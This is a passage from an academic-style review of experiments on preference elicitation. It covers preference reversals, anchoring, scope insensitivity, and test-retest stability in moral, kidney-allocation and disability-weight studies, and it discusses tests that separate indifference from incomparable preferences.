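Tversky and his co-authors proposed that the most important attribute, such as lives or technical knowledge, counts for more in choosing than in matching. Fischer and Hawkins extended this work in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*. People more often favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute when they chose, or said how strongly they preferred one option, than when they matched options or gave an equivalent in money. Ratings fell in between.

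One explanation is that people have different goals when choosing and matching. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that people give more weight to the most important attribute when they are trying to tell options apart than when they are trying to make them equal. A person who has to pick one option can choose the one that is better on the most important attribute. This doesn't help with matching, where she has to work out how much of one attribute makes up for another.

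Someone may have a clear preference between two options that she has just matched in value. Slovic tested this in 1975 by asking people to make pairs of options equally attractive and later to choose between them. People usually chose the option that was better on the attribute they considered more important. If the matches had been true ties, the choices should have shown no pattern.

The difference between matching and choosing can mislead someone using the small-improvement test. Suppose a respondent says that A, where malaria ends, and B would be equally good if B secured 200 species. In matching, she values the end of malaria at 100 points and each species at half a point. When choosing, she gives health more weight and values the end of malaria at 125 points. She then prefers A to B, although she has just called them equal.

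If the questioner adds a clinic to A, the respondent will choose A+, and the questioner may conclude that the tie was real. If the questioner adds one species to B instead, she will still choose A, and this may look like a preferential gap. Both conclusions would be wrong, because she strictly preferred A before either improvement. The questioner should check how she chooses between the matched worlds before improving either.

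Matching also requires people to give an exact number when they may not have one. A respondent who cannot compare A with any version of B that secures between 100 and 400 species still has to write a number. If she writes 200, her answer looks the same as a precise judgement of indifference. Some researchers also use such imprecision to explain preference reversals.

### Ratings and judging one option at a time

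People can rank options differently when they rate them than when they choose between them, even though a rating doesn't ask for a trade-off or a sum of money. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment by Nowlis and Simonson in which participants saw several products together. Those who had to choose favoured cheaper products, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave, while those who rated how likely they were to buy each product favoured more expensive ones, such as a $179 Panasonic.

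People often rate or price options one at a time, but to choose, they must consider the options together. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, isolated this difference by asking 116 students the same question, how much they would pay for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the smaller or $20 for the larger, a difference that was not statistically significant by itself. Students who saw both offered an average of $19 for the smaller and $27 for the larger.

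Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. Students who see both dictionaries learn that one has twice as many entries, so they give the number of entries more weight.

A study of CD players tested this explanation by making an unfamiliar attribute easier to judge. Player 1 held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, while Player 2 held 20 discs and had 0.01% distortion. Some participants also learned that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. Their average offers were:

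| Told the usual range of distortion? | How participants saw the players | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Together | $228 | $204 |
| No | Separately | $212 | $256 |
| Yes | Together | $222 | $186 |
| Yes | Separately | $222 | $177 |

The reversal disappeared once participants could tell whether a distortion figure was good or bad. This suggests that the first group had also cared about sound quality but could not judge it from a single number.

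Hsee and colleagues report the same kind of reversal for causes as different as those in A and B. When people considered skin cancer among farm workers alongside Australian mammals that hunters had nearly wiped out, they offered more to fight the cancer, but when they considered each problem separately, they offered more to save the mammals. Hsee and colleagues think people judge a single problem against others of its kind. Skin cancer may seem minor for a human health problem, while the near-extinction of a species is serious for an ecological one. Seeing the two together leads people to compare human health with wildlife.

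Someone who rates World A and World B on separate pages could give B the higher score because it solves a very large wildlife problem, yet choose A when asked to pick between them. Judging worlds separately can even make an improvement look like a loss. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dishes valued 24 intact dishes more than a set with the same 24, 7 more intact dishes and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more. Similarly, a respondent might score A+ below A if the extra clinic made her think about how few clinics there are.

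Comparing worlds side by side corrects this mistake, but it doesn't always produce the better judgement, because drawing attention to the differences between the worlds can cause the focusing illusion.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary starting point

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported that an irrelevant number can affect a whole set of valuations. They showed MBA students at MIT six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay.

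Students whose digits were in the highest fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the lowest fifth. But their answers were orderly relative to one another. Almost everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines. In another experiment, participants who first considered a high payment for listening to an unpleasant noise later demanded more than those who had considered a low one, but both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer.

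Later experiments have found weaker effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found very little anchoring for ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and found an effect that was about half as large and not statistically significant. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) found a moderate average effect in a meta-analysis. So a random number probably changes what people will pay for a keyboard by less than the original study suggested. How much it would change their valuation of World B is unclear, since they have no market price to guide them.

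Even if such effects are small, the experiments show a problem with treating consistent answers as evidence of a prior preference. Suppose a questioner first asks one respondent whether she would pay $10 to secure a species. She then offers $12 for one species, $20 for two and $60 for ten. A second respondent, first asked about $50, offers $60, $100 and $300 for the same numbers of species. Each offers more for more species, and a smooth utility function would fit either set of answers. But if the starting price alone explains the difference, neither set shows how much the respondent valued a species before the questions began.

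Asking either respondent more questions of the same kind might only produce answers consistent with her first. The questioner could learn more by randomly varying the starting price. If the starting price affects the amounts people offer but not how they rank the worlds, the ranking may reflect a prior preference even though the amounts do not.

### Whether people pay more to save more birds

Economists have disputed the value of such answers most fiercely in environmental cases. Contingent valuation uses surveys to ask people what they would pay for something no market sells, such as clean water or the survival of a species. The results can influence how much a polluter has to pay, and the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska made the method a legal issue.

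In a study that Exxon funded, Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in uncovered ponds of waste oil. One group was told that covering the ponds would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88. This lack of response to the size of a benefit is called scope insensitivity. Critics of contingent valuation took it as evidence that people were paying for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause and placed no particular value on the birds.

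Richard Carson, who had worked on Alaska's own survey of the damage, replied that the study was badly designed. The text also described the birds as much less than 1%, less than 1% or about 2% of the population, so respondents who paid attention to the percentages were responding to similar amounts. Carson collected many other studies in which people offered significantly more for a larger benefit, and argued that well-designed surveys usually pass this test.

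Hsee and colleagues' work gives another reason not to conclude that people were indifferent to the number of birds. They asked 294 students to rate an applicant based on her score in an unfamiliar exam. When students had no information about the usual scores, the average rating rose only from 5.13 for a score of 1,100 to 5.84 for 1,400. When they knew that these were the lowest and highest possible scores, it rose from 3.04 to 8.30. Similarly, someone who reads only that 20,000 birds will die may not know whether that is a large number.

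The dispute has moved from whether offers increase with scope to whether they increase enough. Saving 100 times as many birds need not be worth 100 times as much, since people may value each additional bird less. Desvousges and other critics therefore propose an adding-up test. Under this test, the amount people would pay for one part of a benefit, plus the amount they would pay for the second part once they have the first, should roughly equal the amount they would pay for both together. In a survey about rivers and lakes, Desvousges, Mathews and Train found that the amounts for the parts added up to much more than the amount for the whole. Supporters of contingent valuation disagree with how the test was done and what it is said to show. Most researchers now accept that careful surveys can detect some sensitivity to scope, but they still disagree about whether the amounts are reliable enough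 to use.

Weak sensitivity to scope can also make a ranking depend on how the questioner divides the worlds. Suppose a respondent would pay $100 for World A, $80 for World B, and $80 for each half of B's species when asked about that half separately. A ranks higher if the questioner asks about B as a whole, but B ranks higher, at $160, if the questioner asks about each half and adds the answers.

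### Constructed or discovered preferences

These results have led to two views of what happens when someone answers. Slovic argues that people often construct a preference in response to the question, using whatever method the question makes easiest. Plott, who had tested the reversals with Grether, proposed in 1996 that people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to discover them. On his view, the early reversals are mistakes by people new to the task.

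If practice reveals stable preferences, people's answers to different questions should become more consistent with practice. Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, tested this by having participants price bets in an auction where the second-best bid sets the winner's price. After five rounds, participants' bids were mostly consistent with their choices, and the usual kind of reversal was no longer more common than the opposite kind. This is some of the best evidence for Plott's view. Incentives alone seem to help less. *Preference Reversals* (2010) notes that adding them in early studies did little to change the overall rate of reversals, though researchers still debate their effect.

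Repetition may not explain the auction results. Participants who priced bets individually gave answers similar to the auction group's in the first round but different ones by the fifth. Collins and James (2015) point out that Cox and Grether had replaced an individual decision with a market. In a market, people can learn about their own preferences by seeing the consequences of their bids, but they also see what other people bid.

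Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) tried to tell whether repeated auctions help people discover preferences they already have or pull their bids towards earlier market prices. Other people's bids shouldn't affect what a bet is worth to someone who already knows its prizes and probabilities, but participants' bids did move towards the earlier prices. This suggests that markets can produce consistent answers partly by giving everyone the same anchor. To show that people are discovering existing preferences, researchers would need to find that people's answers settle on the same values whatever prices they see first.

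The other experiments don't all favour the same view. The CD player study fits Plott's view well, since people seem to have cared about sound quality before they knew how to judge it. Missing information can't explain the difference between choice and matching in the same way, because people who chose between the road safety programmes knew all the costs and deaths. Plott could reply that matching is an unfamiliar task and that people would improve with practice. Almost everyone wanted the keyboard more than the trackball, whatever number they had started with, so the constructed view can't explain every part of their preferences either.

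Even if Plott is right about bets, none of the conditions he considers necessary hold for people comparing A and B. They can't choose A several times, live with the results and correct their mistakes, and they lose nothing by giving an answer they would later regret. They can think for longer or answer the question in several forms, but they still won't find out what it would have been like to live in the world they picked.

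## Whether people give the same answer twice

A respondent may choose World A one week and World B the next, even when the question's wording and format stay the same. Researchers have measured how often answers change by asking people the same question again in studies of moral dilemmas, choices between patients and comparisons of illnesses.

### How to measure stability

Percentage agreement is the share of repeated questions that people answer the same way both times. Studies that repeat a question many times often report instead how frequently each person gave their more common answer, which is usually a higher figure. For example, someone who picks World A 85% of the time gives the same answer on any two occasions only 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). Chance also raises the second figure. Someone who answers by tossing a coin will give the same answer on any two occasions half the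 time, but over six repetitions they will give their more common answer about 66% of the time on average.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a respondent picks the option about people in nine out of ten pairs, with those nine chosen at random. Two sets of her answers will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. This high agreement is due to chance alone, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

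Prices and ratings need a different measure because they are numbers. The standard gamble, which applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's method to health, also produces numerical answers. Respondents state what chance of full health, with death as the alternative, would make a gamble exactly as good as living with a certain illness. Suppose three people answer 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and a month later they answer 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The ordinary correlation between the two sets is 1, even though every answer rose by 0.1. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between people. Those differences have a variance of 0.04 here, and the general rise adds 0.005, so the version that counts a general rise as disagreement gives 0.04/0.045 = 0.89.

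A between-group rank correlation measures how closely the rankings of whole groups match, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the opposite order. Researchers first combine the answers from each country into a single ranking for that country.

Groups can agree closely even if their members often change their answers. Suppose that 1,000 people in each of two countries choose between A and B, and each person has a 60% chance of picking A each time. About 600 people in each country will choose A, give or take 15 or so, and both countries will rank A first. But a person who answers twice will give the same answer only 52% of the time.

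### Moral dilemmas

Psychologists often study moral judgement with sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by causing the death of one. In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, Helzer and colleagues (2017) gave 122 adults the same dilemmas in two sessions at least eight days apart. The correlation between people's average answers in the two sessions was 0.66. In two more experiments, with 130 and 327 participants, each person made 32 judgements across eight contexts known to affect the answers. People more willing than others to sacrifice one person in some contexts were also more willing in the rest, and combined scores were almost perfectly consistent.

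Combining judgements makes them look more stable for the same reason that combining people does. If any two single judgements correlate at 0.3 across people, the totals of two separate sets of 16 judgements will correlate at (16 × 0.3)/(1 + 15 × 0.3) = 0.87. So a person can be reliably more willing than her neighbour to sacrifice one life, and still often change her mind about a particular case, such as how she ranks World A against World B.

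In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) asked 288 people, nearly all from the United Kingdom, to judge six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. Participants rated whether the agent should sacrifice one person to save five, from 1 (definitely should) to 7 (definitely should not), with 4 labelled "Neither". The correlation between first and second ratings of a single dilemma also averaged 0.66.

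On average, 49% of the ratings changed. Many changed only in degree, but 14% of all ratings crossed the midpoint, from approving of the sacrifice to opposing it or the reverse. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale. Another 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint. In about three quarters of judgements, the verdict was the same in both weeks.

Participants answered some dilemmas much more consistently than others. 8% reversed their judgement about a transplant case, and 20% reversed it about a case involving gas. Just over half reversed their judgement on at least one of the six dilemmas, so the reversals were not confined to a few erratic people.

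A participant might change her answer because she is unreliable, or because she thought about the dilemma during the week and found a good reason to. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this by inviting everyone back for a third round, since someone who has found a good reason should normally stick to her new view. The results suggest that most of the changes were wavering rather than learning. The odds of changing a rating in the third round were about three times as high for people who had already changed it between the first two. Only 16% of participants said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about any of the dilemmas, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals.

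### Choosing between patients

Choices about who should receive a kidney are closer to comparisons between worlds, because the options differ on several features at once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, the researchers analysed answers from 52 people and repeated six pairs twice in every session. They swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features to make repeated pairs harder to recognise.

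Three of the repeated pairs were easy, and participants gave their more common answer to them at least 99% of the time. The other three divided participants, who gave their more common answer to these 86% to 88% of the time. By the formula above, a person who gives one answer 86% of the time will give the same answer twice about 76% of the time. Individuals varied between 50% and 100% on the pairs that divided participants, and only 5 of the 52 never changed an answer.

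Two of the pairs show what made a difference:

| Feature | Easy pair: patient A | Easy pair: patient B | Hard pair: patient A | Hard pair: patient B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Years on waiting list | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly hours of work afterwards | 30 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight | Underweight | Obese |
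| Frequency of each person's usual answer | 99.0% | 99.0% | 86.4% | 86.4% |

The patients in each pair differ on all five features, so the number of differences can't explain the gap in stability. In the easy pair, nearly every feature favours patient A. In the hard pair, patient B would gain more years and work more hours, while patient A has a dependent and has waited longer.

Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how close each choice was for each participant. They fitted weights for the five features to the participant's answers and used them to calculate a priority score for every patient. On the controversial pairs, participants' answers were more stable when the two patients' scores were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43.

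Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the instability. Participants took an average of 13.7 seconds when they changed from their usual answer to the hard pair above, compared with 9.1 seconds when they gave their usual answer. People who were clicking through the survey would probably have made their unusual choices faster.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with more people and eight features per patient. The analysis covered 404 of the 1,410 participants, who each gave valid answers in at least three sessions. These participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The general public may do so more often, since people who return for three sessions and pass the attention checks are probably more careful than those who don't.

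The six repeated pairs had different patterns of trade-offs. Participants' answers were most stable when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. They were less stable when two features favoured each patient and the remaining four were equal, or when four favoured each. Again, trade-offs mattered more than the number of differences. But a patient who is ahead on seven features is usually well ahead overall, so, unlike the experiments on phone plans, these pairs don't separate the effects of dissimilarity and a small value gap.

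Participants' answers were also less stable on pairs that were difficult for them according to their fitted weights. Each study's method has a weakness that the other avoids. Boerstler and colleagues fitted the weights to all of a participant's answers, including those to the repeated pairs whose stability they wanted to explain. Keswani and colleagues left out the repeated pairs, but erratic answers shrink the fitted weights, so every choice looks closer for an erratic person. Boerstler and colleagues removed that effect by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. Since both studies found the same relationship, neither weakness is likely to account for it.

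These measures of difficulty come from choices, but people can describe difficulty that their choices do not show. In interviews about similar kidney decisions, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) found several people who changed their view of whether a feature mattered while explaining it. It also quotes participants who wanted more information before giving a definite judgement and said that this might change their first answer. A survey that allowed only "patient A" or "patient B" would not have recorded their hesitation.

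### Settling on a rule

Repeated questions can change how people decide. To study this, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session, then measured how well the models' predictions agreed on thousands of new pairs, using a statistic similar to kappa. Agreement between two sessions fell slightly as the time between them grew, with a correlation of −0.12.

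The participants with the most stable answers and models tended to rely more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. This could support Plott's view that people discover their preferences with practice. It could also mean that they were tired and had started to ignore most of the information. Choices alone can't show which explanation is right. The last session is the best guide to what people prefer if they were learning, but the first is the best guide if they were tired.

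Participants whose answers and models were both unstable used many features throughout and kept changing how much weight each received. When a model was trained on some of one participant's answers and used to predict the rest, its error rate was on average 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable group. Some may have answered at random. Others may have judged each case on its merits without a fixed rule, which is a reasonable way to make a serious decision but doesn't produce a single ranking.

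### Comparing very different illnesses

The best evidence that people can compare unlike outcomes comes from the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health people around the world lose to each disease and injury. To add up losses as different as deafness and back pain, the study gives each condition a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (death). A panel of health experts set the weights in the 1990s, but critics objected to both the choice of panel and its methods.

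To get new weights, Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, surveyed 30,230 members of the public in 167 countries. They used household samples in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and an open online survey. Participants read short descriptions of two people in different states of health and had to pick the healthier one. Salomon and colleagues reported highly consistent results across cultures, contrary to the popular idea that such judgements vary widely between them.

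Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues repeated the survey in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden with 255 health states (*Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, 2015). Correlations between pairs of countries ranged from 0.86 to 0.94. The final weights ran from 0.004 for mild anaemia and slightly impaired distance vision to 0.677 for severe multiple sclerosis. Later global weights draw on both surveys, using the answers of over 60,000 people (*Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*), and cover 235 health states (*The burden of mental disorders in the Eastern Mediterranean region, 1990–2015*).

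This is strong agreement, given that the conditions affect quite different parts of life. If nobody could compare such conditions, the fitted scores would be mostly noise, and the scores from Hungary would not predict those from Sweden.

The European survey also shows how unstable the individual answers underlying these correlations can be. About 2,100 participants received the same pair as their first and fifteenth questions. They gave the same answer 75% of the time when the two descriptions stayed in the same order and 73% when the order was reversed. Chance agreement would be 50%, so kappa is about 0.5.

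Carelessness may explain some of these changes, and a forced choice makes it impossible to say how much of the rest comes from indecision. If every participant gave her usual answer to each comparison 85% of the time, about 75% of repeated answers would agree. The figure would be the same if participants always gave the same answer to half of the comparisons and tossed a coin for the other half. In that case people would have no settled answer to half of the comparisons, but the coin tosses would split evenly and leave the group's ranking much the same.

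### Agreement on order and agreement on amounts

Participants in these surveys judged who was healthier, which is narrower than a preference. Someone may think that a blind person is healthier than a person with severe asthma and still prefer to have asthma. "Healthier" gives everyone the same standard for comparing the conditions, like the covering values that Walasek and Brown describe, but there is no such standard for choosing between ending malaria and saving mammals.

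Haagsma and colleagues also asked participants which of two health programmes had produced the greater benefit, a question much more like a comparison between worlds. One programme had saved 1,000 people from an illness that kills quickly. The other had saved between 1,500 and 10,000 people from an illness that causes lifelong problems but doesn't kill.

People's answers hardly changed with the number of people helped. When the second programme helped 10,000 people instead of 1,500, the share who chose it rose by only 12 percentage points among people with the least education and 19 among those with the most. Answers also varied little between mild and severe illnesses. Haagsma and colleagues concluded that the method might not suit online surveys of the public, and used the earlier global weights to set their scale. So the public's comparisons ranked illnesses fairly reliably, but its choices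 between programmes did not show how many cases of an illness were as bad as one death.

Other surveys also found more agreement about order than about amounts. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* reports a survey of 37,318 people that used nearly the same method as the global study. The Japanese and global weights were highly correlated, yet for 55 of 226 health states one weight was more than twice the other. A policymaker could therefore agree with the global ranking but divide a budget very differently from one who used the global weights.

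Even the order can change between studies. In *Disability Weights Estimates From India in 2018*, people from two Indian states ranked about a dozen conditions similarly (a correlation of 0.82), but the correlation with the global weights was only 0.10. *Review of disability weight studies* reports rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.52 between the 2010 global weights for twelve diseases and three earlier sets. Correlations over so few conditions are imprecise, and the studies differed in whom they asked and how they described the illnesses. Still, the high figures come mainly from asking different people the same question in the same way, so they are better evidence of reliability than of validity.

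### Judging a whole transplant system

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare pairs of possible policy outcomes for the whole American heart transplant system, without describing any individual patient. The outcomes differed in six ways, including years of life gained per heart, survival on the waiting list and access for disadvantaged patients. In one example, switching to the second option would prevent 692 deaths a year on the waiting list but give 55 fewer transplants to people from poor communities.

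Participants could also answer "too close to call". The 26 people who finished, all from academic communities, answered an average of about 40 questions each. The researchers used these answers to fit each person's utility function, which scores an outcome by adding up its six features with fixed weights. Each participant then answered ten more randomly chosen questions to test the function's predictions.

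The functions predicted 75.8% of these answers. Leaving out the answers of "too close to call" raised the figure to 80.0%. It rose to 93.6% when, in addition, an answer counted as wrong only if the function favoured the other option by more than 0.1. Most of the failures therefore involved outcomes with nearly equal values under the function, which is where a noisy but complete ranking would be expected to fail.

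The margin is larger than it seems. Under the participants' average weights, current American policy scored 0.308 in a simulation, and the best policy possible with perfect foresight scored 0.466. A participant's answer could contradict her own function by almost two thirds of that gap without counting as an error. Answers to close pairs never count as errors, even if people choose at random, so the 93.6% figure is little evidence of how well the functions predict close choices.

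Participants called only 12 of the 260 test pairs too close, far fewer than the weighted-sum functions predicted wrongly. Some of the wrong predictions may have come from people who were undecided and picked an option anyway, and others from people with firm preferences that a simple weighted sum can't represent. Zilberstein and colleagues tried to capture such preferences by giving language models the written reasons that 13 participants had provided. None of the language models predicted the answers better than the weighted sums did, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Repeating the test questions would have helped distinguish the two explanations, because undecided people should change their answers more often than people with firm preferences.

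### Asking about whole worlds again

None of these experiments asked people to compare whole societies or futures on two occasions. The transplant study comes closest in subject, but its test questions measured how predictable people were, and a person can be hard to predict even if she always answers the same question the same way.

Researchers can't safely assume that three quarters of answers about A and B would also stay the same. If stability depends on the value gap divided by the dissimilarity, answers about worlds this different should be less stable, unless the respondent thinks one world is much better. The descriptions of A and B are also less complete. Every kidney patient was described with values for the same features, but a respondent may imagine in the first session that a vaccine ended malaria and in the second that insecticide did. Researchers would need to ask what she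 assumed each time.

Researchers would also have to prevent a participant from simply remembering her earlier answer. The kidney experiments mixed the repeated pairs with dozens of similar ones, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names. Neither method would do much to stop her recognising a world where peach ice cream is the only food. Rewording the description might help, but it could also lead her to picture a different world.

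## Telling indifference from inability to compare

A respondent who says she can't tell whether World A or World B is better may be indifferent between ending malaria and securing the threatened mammals, but her answer could have other explanations. Economists have designed several experiments to distinguish between these explanations, mostly by changing what happens to people who don't choose.

### Four explanations and what they predict

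- Exact indifference: she values the two worlds equally.
- Noise: she values one world slightly more, but her sense of their values wavers too much for her to tell.
- Undiscovered preference: her values already favour one world, but she hasn't worked this out, perhaps because she doesn't know how many children die of malaria.
- Preferential gap: she neither prefers one world nor is indifferent, and there may be nothing more for her to discover.

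The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | One world improves slightly | She answers again | She gets more facts or time | She can pay a little to postpone | She can let a coin decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact indifference | She chooses the improved world | Her answers may vary without favouring either | New facts may break the tie | She won't pay | She may accept a free toss but won't pay for one |
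| Noise | She chooses it slightly more often | Her answers vary but favour the better world | More thought makes her more consistent | She may pay if she expects to see the difference more clearly | She may accept a free toss when the worlds seem close |
| Undiscovered preference | She may still be unable to say | Her answers may vary until she finds out | Her answer settles | She may pay if she expects to find out | She may accept a free toss for now |
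| Preferential gap | She may still be unable to say | Her answers may vary or follow a habit | She may still be unable to say | She may pay to avoid choosing now | She may accept a free toss |

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that researchers often treat changing answers to the same risky choice as evidence against stable, complete preferences. Such changes are weak evidence of a gap in someone's preferences, because all four explanations are consistent with them. Someone who would pay to have a coin toss decide doesn't fit any of the four well. She may like randomising, which is compatible with complete preferences if the coin toss counts as a separate option.

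### Paying to postpone

An indifferent person has no reason to give up anything to postpone a choice. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) tested for incomplete preferences on this basis in *Are preferences complete?*. Participants compared a lottery with a sum of money. They could commit immediately to a slightly improved version of either, or keep both original options open and choose between them a week later. Someone indifferent between the originals would prefer either improved version to both of them, so she would commit. Someone unable to compare the originals might wait, because neither improvement would be enough to decide between them. This is the small-improvement test with waiting as a third option. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete".

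Waiting also makes sense for someone who expects to discover her preference during the week or thinks her tastes might change. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) raise this objection to all experiments that let people defer a choice.

In one such study using real goods, *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) showed 374 people sets of up to five headsets. The headsets cost about the same but differed in ways that were hard to compare. For example, one was wireless but came from a little-known brand. Some participants had to pick a headset from every set. Others could answer "I'm not choosing now", which cost them £1 in one experiment and 50p in another if that set was the one that determined their payoff. One participant in four won a headset.

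In the main analysis of 282 participants, about 35% of those who could defer did so at least once. In the £1 experiment, participants could try the headsets before their final choice, so deferring may have been a way to buy information. In the 50p experiment, they learned nothing new but did not defer significantly less often. Buying information therefore can't fully explain why people deferred, though they may still have wanted more time to think.

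People also deferred when there was nothing to compare. In the £1 experiment, 58 participants deferred on at least one set that contained a single headset. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded them from the main analysis because it was unclear what their other deferrals meant.

Among the remaining participants, 71% of those who could defer made perfectly consistent choices, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. Part of this difference is because people who defer make fewer choices, so they have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. To estimate this effect, the researchers simulated people who chose at random from the same sets. About 10% of the simulated people were consistent when they faced only the sets on which participants had not deferred, and almost none were when they faced every set. Subtracting these rates from the observed ones leaves 61% for participants who could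 defer and 57% for those who had to choose.

The participants' answers to a personality questionnaire give better evidence that forcing a choice matters. The researchers compared the most indecisive third of participants with the most decisive third:

| | Most decisive third: fully consistent | Most indecisive third: fully consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 70% | 47% |
| Could defer | 72% | 78% |

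Indecisive people contradicted themselves more often than others only when they had to choose. This would be expected if their preferences had gaps and they were guessing. But they could also have had complete, noisy preferences and avoided choosing, when they could, on the closest comparisons, where they were most likely to make mistakes.

### How far an option can improve without settling the choice

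Researchers can also measure how much an option has to change before a person is sure of her preference. Suppose someone compares a lottery with a series of rising sums of money. She is sure she prefers the lottery to £4 or less, sure she prefers £9 or more to the lottery, and unsure about the sums in between, which make up her imprecision interval. If her preferences were complete and free of noise, she could be indifferent at one sum at most.

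Butler and Loomes, in *Imprecision as an Account of the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (2007), asked people for such ranges and compared them with repeated choices between the same lotteries. A wide range could help explain why people choose a safe bet but put a higher price on a risky one. Someone who is unsure whether the risky bet is worth 350 or 650 points can price it at 550 without believing it is better than a safe bet they price at 400. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, the evidence is mixed on how much imprecision contributes to these reversals.

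Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer developed the method further in *On Preference Imprecision* (2015). For each sum, participants could say that they surely preferred the lottery, surely preferred the money, or were unsure. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) reports that 87% were unsure at least once. Participants also had to mark one sum as their best estimate of where their preference switched, and only this estimate affected their payment. They could therefore exaggerate the range of sums they were unsure about, or report no such range, without changing their payment.

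In 1980s experiments, Cohen and colleagues also had people compare risky options with sums of money. When participants said "I do not know", the experimenter chose for them, and only about 10% were indecisive. The experiments differed in other ways too, but a questioner should be wary of treating either percentage as the share of people who have gaps.

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, used a list of choices in which declining to choose had a real consequence. Participants could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns, each containing a total of 100 red and black balls. They knew the mix in Urn A, which changed from row to row so that their chance of winning from it ran from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. They did not know the mix in Urn B, which stayed the same. In each row they could choose A or B,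 or tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device chose for them.

This list improves Urn A in small steps. If a participant is indifferent when Urn A gives a 40% chance of winning, she should prefer Urn A at 45%. She should therefore tick "indifferent" only once, but 48% of participants ticked it at least twice, usually in neighbouring rows. "Indifferent" was the only alternative to picking an urn, so people who couldn't compare the urns may have ticked it too.

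Participants might have ticked "indifferent" more than once because they couldn't notice such small differences in value. To test this, Cettolin and Riedl replaced Urn B with a guaranteed €7.50. Only 10% of participants then did so, although the steps were the same size. So the unknown urn seems to have caused most of the repeated ticks.

A gap also predicts which rows people will find difficult. Suppose a participant thinks Urn B's chance of winning is between 33% and 47%. She won't be able to rank the urns when Urn A offers 35%, 40% or 45%. If Urn B's prize rises to €20 and she values money in proportion to its amount, the difficult range moves up by a third, to between 44% and 63%. When the researchers raised the prize to €20, more participants ticked "indifferent" at 55% and 60%, as this account predicts.

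The results come from small samples. The main analysis covered 35 of 55 participants and excluded those who had made a clearly inferior choice at one end of the list. Including everyone gave similar results.

### Why people leave a choice to chance

A participant who ticked "indifferent" several times might have wanted the coin toss itself. Tossing a coin between a known and an unknown urn reduces her exposure to the unknown one, and someone who dislikes unknown odds may strictly prefer the toss to either urn, even if she has complete preferences.

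Cettolin and Riedl (2019) later tested this in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* by asking people to pay a small amount for the coin flip. Someone with complete preferences can be exactly indifferent in only one row, so if she chooses the coin flip in several, she must strictly prefer it in most of them. She should then be willing to pay for it if the price is low enough. Of the participants who had repeatedly chosen the coin flip, about half were never willing to pay, as if their preferences were incomplete. About a third behaved as if they liked randomising, and the rest fitted both explanations. The test could misclassify someone who liked randomising but valued it at less than the price.

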